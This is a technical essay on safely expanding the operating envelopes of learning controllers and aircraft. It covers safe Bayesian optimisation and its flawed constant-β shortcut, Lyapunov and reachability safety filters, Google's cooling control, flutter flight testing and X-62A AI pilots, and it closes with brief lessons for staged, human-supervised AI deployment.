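Sukhija and colleagues simulated a robot arm reaching for a target, with 20 runs of 200 tests. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started, while GoSafeOpt found a separate region and a considerably better controller there. On average, 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's tests were safe, compared with 100 per cent of SafeOpt's. On a real arm moving near a wall, three runs of 50 tests produced no failures, and in at least one trial a backup controller turned the arm away from the wall. The researchers had already chosen the model's settings using a simulator and cautious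 trials on the arm, so the result depends partly on that preparation.

### The shortcut that voids the guarantee

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt or its variants they knew of used a shortcut, usually setting the multiplier β to a constant instead of computing it. The guarantee doesn't hold for an arbitrary constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for the drone, Turchetta and colleagues used 3 for GoOSE, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4.

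With the multiplier from the original proof, the ranges would be so wide that SafeOpt would hardly ever certify anything new. That multiplier is √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)), where t is the number of tests and γ measures how much t tests can reveal about the function. Even with γ = 1, ten tests and a δ of 1 per cent, it is more than 300.

In the drone and GoOSE experiments, the researchers also dropped the rate limit L, which is hard to know, and certified any setting whose own lower bound was above the threshold. Sui and colleagues had suggested this option, which makes safety depend entirely on the kernel and β.

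To find out whether the constant matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 data sets for each. With β = 2, the ranges failed to contain the whole function for 27 per cent of the data sets on average. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with β = 2 and everything else set correctly or cautiously. It tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

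They also tried a version that computes β from a newer and much tighter formula. With the correct norm and a δ of 1 per cent, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe. When they told the algorithm that the norm was 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs were. Results for all 100 functions put these numbers in context:

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
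|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Computed β, norm understated as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Computed β, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Computed β, norm overstated as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Rate limit and noise limit only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

So the 2,862 failures came from the worst of the 100 functions, and the average failure rate across the functions was about 4 per cent. That is about four times the rate a user would have accepted by choosing a δ of 1 per cent, and an operator can't tell in advance whether a real system resembles the average function or the worst one. The drone experiment had no failures, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because an implementation that fails in 29 per cent of runs will get through any single run safely 71 per cent of the time.

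Computing β correctly restores the guarantee only if the user knows the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an upper bound on it from realistic knowledge of a system. Overestimating the norm is safe but can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

Their preferred remedy, in the last row of the table, doesn't use the norm. It certifies a setting at distance r from a test if y − E − L × r is at least the threshold, where y is the measured score and E is the largest possible measurement error. With a measurement of 0.8 at setting 1.0, an E of 0.1 and an L of 2, it certifies settings up to 1.35. It uses the Gaussian process only to help choose among certified settings, so a badly chosen kernel can waste tests but can't make one unsafe. If L and E are right, no test is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability. There is no proof that the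 method will find the best reachable setting, but it ended up with better settings on average than any other version in the table.

This is a substantial improvement, because engineers can sensibly argue about how fast a temperature or a vibration changes, but not about a norm. L is still an assumption, though. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it requires tests that must themselves be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, but a certificate that relies on a simulation is only as good as the simulator.

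The failure rates for a constant β come from artificial functions of a single variable, so they don't show how often real machines have been put at risk. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications still use a constant β, and they think it can produce usefully cautious behaviour even without a guarantee. They also cite a 2019 study in which badly chosen model settings led to safety violations. It seems fair to treat SafeOpt with a constant β as a careful search method, but an operator shouldn't present its output as a certificate.

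### Newer bounds and many dimensions

Recent work has mostly tried to justify the ranges better. The usual formulas for β assume that measurement errors have the same spread at every setting and that very large errors are rare. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) adapts SafeOpt to other kinds of noise. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the ranges with limits derived differently and proves that the tests are safe with high probability. Both methods still need a safe setting to start from.

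Having many adjustable numbers is a more basic obstacle. SafeOpt checks a finite list of settings, usually a grid. The drone's two numbers, with 100 values each, gave 10,000 combinations. The runway-landing software described earlier has six ranges in its operational design domain, so a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion points. Fiedler and colleagues consider grids impractical for more than about three adjustable numbers.

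They therefore propose a version that needs no grid. Each test certifies a ball of settings around the one tested, and the algorithm searches inside these balls for the next setting to test. They tried it on standard test functions with two, six and ten dimensions. But to set L, they first evaluated each function on a fine grid, which nobody could safely do with a real system.

A faster search also doesn't make each test certify more. If a test certifies a third of the range of each adjustable number, it covers a third of all settings when there is one number, but at most one in 59,049 when there are ten. An operator can use these methods to raise a speed limit or tune a few controls, but could hardly cover every combination of speed, rain, light, traffic and road type, so people still have to decide which few of these to expand.

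### Accepting a few violations

Another approach allows some unsafe tests but limits how many. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents a method guaranteed to keep the fraction of unsafe tests in a run at or below a chosen rate α. The guarantee holds for any safety function, so the user doesn't have to assume a limit on how fast the function changes or a bound on its norm. With α = 5 per cent and 200 tests, at most 10 can be unsafe. If the safety measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and the user must know how likely large measurement errors are.

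The method builds on online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's margins in response to its past mistakes. In the usual form, a mistake widens the margin by η(1 − α) and a success narrows it by ηα, where η is a step size. With α = 5 per cent, one mistake widens the margin by as much as 19 successes narrow it. If mistakes occur more often than one time in 20, the margin grows until they become rarer. This works however jagged the function is, because the correction depends only on past mistakes and successes.

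α can't be zero, because the method uses violations, in part, to set its margin. Somebody also has to notice each violation in time to account for it in the next test, so the method is a poor fit for harm that takes months to appear. The guarantee also ignores severity, so a moment of discomfort counts the same as a broken spine. The method is therefore reasonable for choosing among films or mildly unpleasant stimuli, where an operator can say how many bad results are tolerable. It would be useless for a flight test, because the first violation could destroy the aircraft.

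## Growing the safe region of a machine in motion

SafeOpt and related methods mostly give each setting one score for a whole test. That is too coarse for a machine that learns while it moves, because an action that does no harm now can make later harm unavoidable. The car described earlier, which travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, is already unsafe when it is 30 metres from a wall, because it can't stop in time. A state is therefore safe only if the machine can avoid harm from then on, and the state has to include speed as well as position.

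### Staying inside and coming back

The machine's state is x, and its policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. The machine's dynamics f give the next state, f(x, π(x)).

An invariant set is a set of states that the machine never leaves once inside. In symbols, S is invariant if f(x, π(x)) is in S for every x in S. A region of attraction is an invariant set from which the machine also ends up at a target state, such as driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. Both depend on the policy, so a state that is safe under one policy may be unsafe under the next.

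Engineers can't check every step of an endless future, so they use a Lyapunov function, which lets them check just one step from each state. It gives each state x a number v(x) that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If every step lowers the marble, it ends up at the bottom. Let V(c) be the set of all states with v(x) ≤ c. If the dynamics are continuous and v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every state in V(c) except the target, then V(c) is a region of attraction. Finding a suitable v can be hard, but for mechanical systems the energy is often a good candidate.

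### A region that grows with the data

Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is 0 and the next state is 0.5x + d(x). Engineers know the first term, and d(x) is whatever their model leaves out, such as friction. Tests have shown that d is at most 0.3 in size for x between −1 and 1, and the engineers assume that d changes by at most 1 per unit of x.

Use |x| as the measure of distance from the target. Between −1 and 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in size. Further out, d could be as large as 0.3 + (|x| − 1), so

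|next state| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.3 + (|x| − 1) = 1.5|x| − 0.7.

This is no larger than |x| as long as 0.5|x| ≤ 0.7, which means |x| ≤ 1.4. The interval from −1.4 to 1.4 is therefore invariant, even though nobody has tested the machine beyond 1. (It isn't quite a region of attraction, because d can keep pushing the machine away from 0. From anywhere short of 1.4, the machine drifts back towards the band within 0.6 of the target.)

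Testers can now start the machine anywhere out to 1.4. If d turns out to be at most 0.3 there too, the same calculation gives

|next state| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.3 + (|x| − 1.4) = 1.5|x| − 1.1,

which is no larger than |x| out to 2.2. In general, data out to a certify the region out to 2a − 0.6, so a third round would reach 3.8. The steps get longer here because the known part of the dynamics pulls the machine back harder the further out it is.

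That depends on what the tests find. If d were as large as 0.7 at 1.4, the machine could land on 1.4 again and the region couldn't grow. The starting data must also reach 0.6 to certify anything, and if they stop exactly there, they certify only the range they cover. As with SafeOpt, the certificate also fails if the assumed rate limit is too low. If d can change by 2 per unit, for example, the machine could go from 1.4 out to 1.8.

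Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, built an algorithm on this idea for machines whose policy improves as they learn:

1. Start with a rough physical model and a policy that already works in a small region around the target.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the model's errors, so that every predicted next state comes with a range.
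3. Improve the policy. Then find the largest c for which v falls at every grid point in V(c), even if the next state is the worst one in its range. The fall must exceed a margin that covers the states between grid points.
4. Consider every combination of a state in V(c) and an action whose worst-case next state is still in V(c). Pick the one with the widest range, drive the machine to that state and try the action.
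5. Add the result to the data and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 allows actions that the current policy would never take, including ones that raise v, as long as the machine ends up in a state from which the policy can bring it back. If an attempted improvement shrinks the region, the operator can return to the previous policy, whose certificate still holds. Under assumptions much like SafeOpt's, Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, every certified region lies inside the true one and no experiment takes the machine outside the true region.

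They tried a practical version on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle, and the starting model gave the pendulum too little mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 data points the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true safe region, which the researchers could check because they had written the simulation. But they had again set the multiplier β to 2 instead of computing it, so the ranges were likely to be right at each state separately, but there was no such assurance for all states together. The experiment shows that the loop can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

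### When measurements contradict the model

A machine can return to its target and still hit something on the way. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) therefore start from the states that the machine must never enter. They use reachability analysis to compute the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the machine out of these states forever, even if unknown forces within a stated bound always push in the worst direction.

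The calculation gives each state a value V(x), the smallest margin the machine will ever have under the best possible control and the worst possible unknown forces. A state is safe if V(x) is at least 0. If a car is 50 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, full braking at 5 metres per second squared stops it 10 metres short, so V is 10. If a wet road might reduce the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs all 50 metres and V is 0. The safe region shrinks as the bound allows for more uncertainty.

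While V is positive, a learning algorithm can take any action. When V reaches 0, a safe controller takes over. This relies on the bound being right, so Fisac and colleagues added a second trigger. The software compares the forces it measures with the bound and updates the probability that the bound holds at the current state. If that probability drops below a threshold, the safe controller takes over even well inside the certified region. This shrinks the usable region immediately, whereas recomputing the whole region can take seconds or minutes.

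The researchers tested this on small four-rotor drones flying up and down indoors. In one flight, the learning controller began with all its settings at zero, so the drone fell. The safe controller applied full thrust, caught the drone just above the floor and kept intervening. After about a minute the drone was roughly following its assigned path, which took it down to 10 centimetres, and it never crashed. The interventions slowed the learning, however, because data recorded while the safe controller is flying reveal little about the learning controller.

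In another flight, the drone started with a cautious region and recomputed it after 10 seconds of data. The new region was too large because so little data had made the model overconfident. As the drone descended, it measured forces close to the edge of the new bound. These readings set off the second trigger, and the safe controller protected the drone by repeatedly stopping it from going lower. With 20 seconds of data, the software computed a region between the other two in size, and the drone resumed its path.

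For the last test, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not account for. The drone hit the ground several times without the second trigger, but with it the drone climbed away and stayed out of the disturbed air. The difference is striking but comes from a single comparison. The fan's effect also grew as the drone descended, so the trigger could detect it before the drone was in danger. A gust that struck at full strength just above the ground would have left much less time to react.

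### From two numbers to a robot arm

Both methods compute their regions on a grid, so, like SafeOpt, they are hard to scale to many dimensions. The pendulum and the drone each had a state of two numbers, a position and a speed, but the state of a robot arm with seven joints has 14.

The margin in step 3 makes this worse. It equals the grid spacing multiplied by [L_v × L_f × (L_π + 1) + L_v], where the three constants limit how fast v, the dynamics and the policy can change. With modest values of 1, 2 and 4, the multiplier is 11, so a spacing of 0.01 requires v to fall by more than 0.11 at every grid point. Close to the target, v is smaller than that, so no policy can pass the check there, and the algorithm has to assume that the starting region is safe. Halving the spacing halves the margin, but for the arm it multiplies the number of grid points by 16,384.

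Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, find that methods across the field need a safe start, set overcautious bounds and scale poorly to many dimensions. Recent work has made some progress on each problem.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do without the grid. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy that engineers have trained on old data or in a simulator. Before each action, it adds the harm so far in the run to a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if the machine takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total is below a budget, the action goes ahead. With a budget of 10 and 4 already spent, an action with an estimate of 5 is acceptable, while one with an estimate of 7 triggers the cautious policy. (The full calculation gives later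 harm less weight.)

SOOPER outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and was also run on real hardware. The proof still depends on the cautious policy being safe in every world consistent with the engineers' initial knowledge, so they now need a trustworthy policy to start from instead of a trustworthy region. The budget also limits average harm, which suits wear and tear better than crashes.

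Other researchers train neural networks to produce the certificate. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, learned a Lyapunov function for a two-joint arm. The arm's tracking error fell by 41 per cent with normal friction and 24 per cent with severe friction, and most of the gain came from the learned function. The method also converged on a seven-joint arm. These results concern accuracy, though, and an arm can follow its path closely without a valid certificate.

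Overcaution may be easier to reduce. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares filters on a safe path that passes close to an obstacle. Two common methods, including the kind of filter Safe-SDL proposes for laboratories, pushed the machine off the path. A filter based on a reachability value let the machine follow it.

Kushwaha and Biron warn that a learned function may behave like a Lyapunov function only on the kind of data it was trained on, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about learned safety filters. This weakness matters for expansion because an operator who wants to widen a region needs the certificate to hold just beyond the training data, where it is less reliable.

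### Google's data centres

A data centre's cooling system has thousands of sensors, far too many to cover its possible states with a grid, but Google put a learned controller in charge of cooling within limits set by people. Since 2016, an AI system had recommended settings that operators checked and carried out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that AI was now controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Google gave the system more authority but deliberately confined it to a narrower range of operation, accepting smaller savings.

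Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits. Operators can switch back to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time, although nobody has proved that switching back works from every state.

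Savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. Gasparik and colleagues attribute the improvement to more data and say they plan to widen the system's limits later, so the figures show how much a system can improve inside a fixed envelope. The savings are measured against performance before AI control, so other causes could have contributed. The announcement doesn't give the limits or the evidence that would justify widening them.

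Later publications are more cautious about savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40 per cent reduction because it wasn't peer reviewed, and cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a learned controller in another working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings aren't always comparable and may not predict what another operator would achieve. According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), full-scale data centres are still at an early stage of using such controllers.

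The most useful account of how to set and relax the limits is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up at two other facilities, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The team adapted Google's method and, for three months at each site, alternated daily between the AI and the existing controller. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions, which the software could guarantee, and 24 on later sensor readings, which the software could only predict. Small violations of the sensor limits were tolerable, which makes cooling a relatively safe setting for learning.

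Some limits turned out to be too tight. When the researchers compared the two controllers' decisions, they found that the old one had sometimes taken actions the AI would have chosen but wasn't allowed to. They worked with the building-controls company Trane to relax those limits. This is a sensible way to choose an expansion step, because the old controller's record is direct evidence about those actions.

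The same record was a poor guide to anything else. The old controller followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged for months, so a model trained on its data could predict energy use well without using the settings. Luo and colleagues ended up training only on data from the AI's own varied operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller as from the AI.

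## How flight testers clear an aircraft point by point

Flutter shaped much of the method flight testers use to expand an envelope. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first formal flutter test to Von Schlippe in Germany in 1935. Before then, crews flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it held together. Von Schlippe flew the aircraft at gradually increasing speeds, shook it at each one, and plotted how strongly it responded, since the response should rise steeply as flutter approaches. This worked on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests, probably because the equipment for shaking it and recording its response was inadequate.

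Crews still shake the aircraft, measure its response and extrapolate to higher speeds. Kehoe explains that this is still dangerous because they have to fly close to the flutter speed before they can detect approaching instability, and a stable aircraft can become unstable within a few knots.

### Before the first flight

Engineers first predict flutter by calculating how air forces will act on the flexing structure at each speed, and they usually test a model in a wind tunnel. Then they do a ground vibration test, in which they shake the real aircraft to find the frequencies at which it naturally vibrates. If the wing twists at a different frequency from the calculated one, the flutter prediction is also suspect.

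The prediction has to leave room for error. A 1993 US military specification, cited in Stoliker's handbook, requires the flutter speed to be at least 15 per cent above the design limit speed. An aircraft designed for up to 500 knots, for example, must not flutter below 575. Engineers can show this margin by combining analysis, wind-tunnel results and flight tests.

Flutter engineers then mark the parts of the planned envelope that need flutter tests and list the combinations of speed and altitude to fly, in order from mild to severe. A series usually begins at high altitude, where the thin air puts less force on the structure. Fighters need more flutter testing than most aircraft because every combination of bombs and fuel tanks changes how the wing vibrates. Even a small structural modification can change the flutter speed a lot, so engineers then have to determine it again.

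The crew also rehearses the test. *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, by Hashii and Thompson, recommends a simulator session with the same pilot and engineers who will carry it out. A pilot who can't reach the right conditions has to repeat the manoeuvre, and each repeat risks overloading the aircraft.

### One test point

At each test point, the pilot holds the speed and altitude steady while a small vane on the wingtip, a control surface moving back and forth, or a tiny explosive charge shakes the aircraft. Sensors record how quickly the vibration dies away, and engineers use this to estimate the damping coefficient g. After n cycles, the vibration has shrunk to exp(−πgn) times its original size.

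After ten cycles, 15 per cent of the vibration is left if g is 6 per cent, and 39 per cent is left if g is 3 per cent. The flutter speed is the speed at which g reaches zero and the vibration never fades. Above that speed g is negative and the vibration grows. If g is minus 3 per cent and the wing vibrates ten times a second, the formula gives more than a hundredfold growth in five seconds, though the wing would probably break first. A crew that exceeds the flutter speed has almost no time to react, so near the edge of the envelope the test plan often doesn't allow the crew to exceed the target speed at all.

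The aircraft sends its measurements to a control room, where engineers check that it is within its limits and predict what will happen at the next point. They also watch the raw signals, because vibration that becomes a cleaner, more regular wave may mean flutter is close, whatever the damping estimate is.

An uneventful flutter test is evidence of safety only if the shaking was strong enough to provoke flutter. Kehoe describes a flight test in the 1950s in which the pilot shook the tail with sharp rudder movements and no flutter occurred. Small rockets then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, passed its flutter tests with rudder movements and natural turbulence, but its tail later shook violently in rough weather.

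### How far to step

Suppose a crew measures damping of 6 per cent at 300 knots, 5 per cent at 330 and 3 per cent at 360. Engineers can extend these three measurements in several reasonable ways:

| Extrapolation | Damping at 370 knots | Damping at 390 knots | Flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to all three points | 2.7% | 1.7% | 423 knots |
| Straight line through the last two | 2.3% | 1.0% | 405 knots |
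| Quadratic curve through all three | 2.1% | 0% | 390 knots |

The curve assumes that damping will keep falling faster. Damping fell by one percentage point in the first 30 knots and two in the next 30, so the curve predicts a loss of three in the 30 after that. If the curve is right, another 30-knot step takes the aircraft to its flutter speed at 390 knots. The line fitted to all three points puts the flutter speed 33 knots higher.

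A 10-knot step would be much safer. The three predictions for 370 knots differ by about half a percentage point and none is near zero, so the crew could take another measurement without relying on any one of them. Measurement error is another reason for caution. The line through the last two points reaches zero at 405 knots, but it would do so at 390 if the true damping at 360 knots were 2.5 per cent, or at 430 if it were 3.5 per cent.

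In practice, the crew should not take even the 10-knot step. The military specification also requires g to be at least 3 per cent at every speed up to the design limit, and Stoliker's handbook advises test crews not to go below that figure. At 360 knots g has already fallen to 3 per cent, though a line through the first two points would have predicted 4 per cent.

With the 15 per cent margin, the design limit speed could be at most 368 knots if flutter starts at 423 knots, or 339 if it starts at 390. The crew has already flown faster than 339 knots. The engineers need to find out why the damping fell so quickly, and possibly change the wing, before anybody flies faster.

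The right step size depends on how much damping is left and how quickly it is changing, so a step that is small in knots can still be too large. This also makes it hard to judge a test programme's progress from speeds alone. NASA's X-59, built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, first went supersonic on 5 June 2026, reaching about Mach 1.1 (Wall, *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*, 2026). A week later it flew at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'*, 2026).

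Before this seemingly big jump, the aircraft had already crossed most of the speed range around Mach 1, which Kehoe considers the most critical for flutter. Whether the jump was cautious depends on the margins the team had measured by then. Ryan (2026) notes in *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions* that flights over communities are planned. Good damping does not indicate how people on the ground will react to the noise.

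### Who can stop and who can continue

The pilot can always stop a flutter test without anyone's agreement, and the test plan has to name who else can. The Flight Test Safety Committee wrote its *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) after a Gulfstream G650 crashed during testing in 2011. Under this guidance, anyone on the team who doubts the safety margin has an absolute obligation to call "abort", and nobody may punish them for it. The team also has to agree beforehand on what each call means, because "abort" may end only the current test point, while "terminate" may activate a device that ends the whole flight. The committee also recommends an independent safety officer who reports to senior management and can halt testing.

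The team sets most of the reasons for stopping in advance. Drawing on Stoliker's handbook, a flutter crew should stop, or at least take smaller steps, if:

- damping approaches 3 per cent;
- damping falls faster than predicted;
- either the flutter engineer or the flight-test engineer sees a significant difference between the measurements and the prediction;
- the pilot notices anything unexpected.

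Deciding to continue involves more people. During a flight, the test director sees all the data and decides whether to go on to the next point. Between flights, more senior people may make the decision. *Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval* describes a European manufacturer where a five-member group reviews the data after each flight that opens a new part of the envelope. The group consists of the company's chief test pilot and two of its senior engineers, plus a pilot and an engineer from the air force's test centre. If they are satisfied, the company's director of flight test can authorise the next step. The group doesn't need to review flights inside the part already opened unless something unexpected happens.

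The air force members give the group an outside view, although the final decision stays with the company. The Flight Test Safety Committee wants an executive-level board to make the final decision to proceed with higher-risk testing, which at least keeps that decision away from people trying to finish the day's test points.

Planned pauses help too. Hashii and Thompson suggest one between testing an aircraft to 80 per cent of its design load and testing it to 100 per cent. A team that is behind schedule and has just had a run of good results is unlikely to pause on its own.

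### A wing built to flutter

Most flutter tests end well short of flutter, so nobody finds out how accurate the predictions were. NASA therefore built a wing that it was willing to lose. The Aerostructures Test Wing was about 46 centimetres long and weighed 1.2 kilograms. An F-15 fighter carried it on a test fixture, and patches on the wing's surface shook it at each test point. Tech Briefs, a NASA magazine, dates the flights to April 2001. After four flights and 21 test points, the wing fluttered and broke up at about 460 knots.

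Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, used the data to compare five methods. Four extrapolate from flight measurements, and the fifth, the flutterometer, starts from a physical model of the wing. It compares the model's response to shaking with the measured response, adds enough uncertainty to the model to cover the difference, and finds the speed up to which the wing would stay stable even in the worst case.

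Lind first made a separate prediction for each of six Mach numbers, using only data from that Mach number. Positive errors in this table are the dangerous ones, because the method predicted a flutter speed that was too high:

| Method | What it uses | Mach numbers with a prediction | Range of errors | Error at Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping extrapolation | Damping at each speed | 4 of 6 | −6.8% to +1.3% | +1.3% |
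| Envelope function | How the vibration fades over time | 4 of 6 | −1.3% to +10.9% | +1.5% |
| Flutter margin | Frequency and damping of two kinds of vibration | 2 of 6 | −0.1% to +1.3% | −0.1% |
| Turbulence model | Response to natural turbulence | 6 of 6 | −10.5% to +283% | +1.7% |
| Flutterometer | Physical model corrected with flight data | 6 of 6 | −2.2% to −1.1% | −2.2% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because the wing only fluttered near Mach 0.80. All five methods came within about 2 per cent there. The "true" flutter speeds at the other five Mach numbers came partly from a model of the wing. The flutterometer looks best overall, since it always gave an answer and always erred on the safe side, but it also relies on a model, so using modelled speeds may have favoured it.

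More importantly, Lind tested how early the methods worked by predicting the flutter speed at 10,000 feet after every test point, using all the data so far. Below about 350 knots, the four methods based on measurements gave scattered predictions and sometimes none at all, because the damping showed no trend towards flutter until the wing had reached about three-quarters of its flutter speed. Above 350 knots, these methods converged on the correct speed. The flutterometer gave a cautious prediction almost from the start, but more data didn't make it more accurate.

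Poor data caused some of the trouble. The shaking often failed to excite the vibration that mattered, and only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping estimate. Small errors in the physical model could also cause large errors in the predicted flutter speed, according to Tech Briefs.

Lind suggests starting with the flutterometer and relying more on measurements as the aircraft approaches the predicted flutter speed. This seems right. The required 15 per cent margin also looks sensible, since it would have covered every positive error in the table except the 283 per cent one, which no engineer would have believed. But these results come from one small wing, and a full-size aircraft can vibrate in many more ways.

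### Flying past the flutter speed

NASA deliberately flew the X-56A, an uncrewed aircraft with flexible wings, faster than the speed at which its airframe would flutter without its flight-control system. The system sensed the wings' motion and moved the control surfaces to damp it.

Active flutter suppression makes lighter and more flexible wings possible, but the envelope then depends on the control system as well as the airframe. Stoliker warned in a 1995 handbook that such a system adds a fourth factor to air forces, springiness and inertia, and at best raises the speed at which flutter begins. Above the airframe's own flutter speed, a failed sensor or a control surface at its limit can let a vibration grow within seconds. Good damping measured with the controller on doesn't show how the aircraft would behave without it, so testers need to know the flutter speed in both conditions. It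 is sensible to use an uncrewed aircraft for these tests.

### Machine-learning pilots

The US Air Force began flying machine-learning pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that one of these AI agents had flown practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team had built up from defensive manoeuvres to head-on attacks, with the two aircraft passing within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

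Over 21 test flights, the team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the last flight tested a different system from the first. Even without the changes, 21 flights would be a short record. An agent that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would still have about an 11 per cent chance of completing all 21 without a rescue. The case for these flights therefore had to rest on things outside the agent, mainly an airframe whose behaviour engineers already knew and a human who could take over. This is a strength for an experiment, because the team could try an unproven agent without having to trust it, but it doesn't show that the agent could do without the human.

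In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 carrying Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His ride showed confidence in the programme but added only one more flight to the evidence.

The Air Force has since widened the tests. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. A second programme that month put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested protections meant to keep agents within limits set by the operator. Bennet (2026), *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, reports that the teams finished the ground tests for both programmes within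 three months.

AI agents have also flown aircraft other than this special one. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control. The conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, so much of what engineers already know about the aircraft should still apply. DARPA plans to test several agents and then groups of aircraft. Flying in groups will be harder than changing the airframe, because each agent will have to respond to the others and a safety pilot can take over only one aircraft.

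### What an AI system may lack

Flutter testers can work in small steps partly because they can order their test conditions by speed. The air forces at 370 knots lie between those at 360 and 380, so damping usually follows a trend, though it sometimes drops suddenly. The requests people send to a general-purpose AI model have no such order. A developer can release the model to more users step by step, or allow mild tasks before dangerous ones, much as the X-62A team flew defensive manoeuvres before head-on attacks. This limits the harm from a failure, but a model that does well on a thousand mild tasks may still fail on the first dangerous one, without any earlier decline in its results to warn the developer.

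Testers also have a physical model, which they can check on the ground and correct in flight. They use it to predict what will happen at the next point, so they can recognize an unexpected result. Nobody can similarly calculate which task will make a language model cause harm. A developer can still write down a cruder prediction before each expansion, such as how often human reviewers will have to block an agent's actions, and stop if the actual rate is very different. It should stop even if the rate is surprisingly low, since the reviewers may be missing actions they should block. Rules about who can stop a test and who must approve the next step don't depend on physics either, and an AI company could adopt them now.

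The hardest part of flight testing to reproduce for AI is the measurement of safety margin. Crews can measure damping to see how close an aircraft is to failure while everything is still fine. Many AI tests record only whether the system passed, not how close it came to failing. Some systems do have useful margins, such as the distance a driverless car keeps from pedestrians. For an AI agent, the number of forbidden actions it attempts might serve, but only if that number rises before serious failures happen, which developers can't assume. NASA learned how early damping gives a warning by letting a wing break. AI developers could likewise push agents to failure in a sealed test environment and check which measurements, if any, changed beforehand.

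## Accidents beyond the tested conditions

The organisations that built the space shuttle Challenger, the Gulfstream G650, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX all tested extensively. Each vehicle had an accident in conditions that the tests had not covered but that somebody had a reason to think were safe. Those reasons were flawed in different ways, so no single check would have caught all four.

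### Challenger and the cold

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster had three of these "field joints", each sealed by two rubber O-rings, one as a backup. When the motor lit, the pressure pulled the joint slightly open, and the rubber had to spring out and close the gap within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, compared a cold O-ring to a brick and a warm one to a sponge, because cold rubber springs back more slowly.

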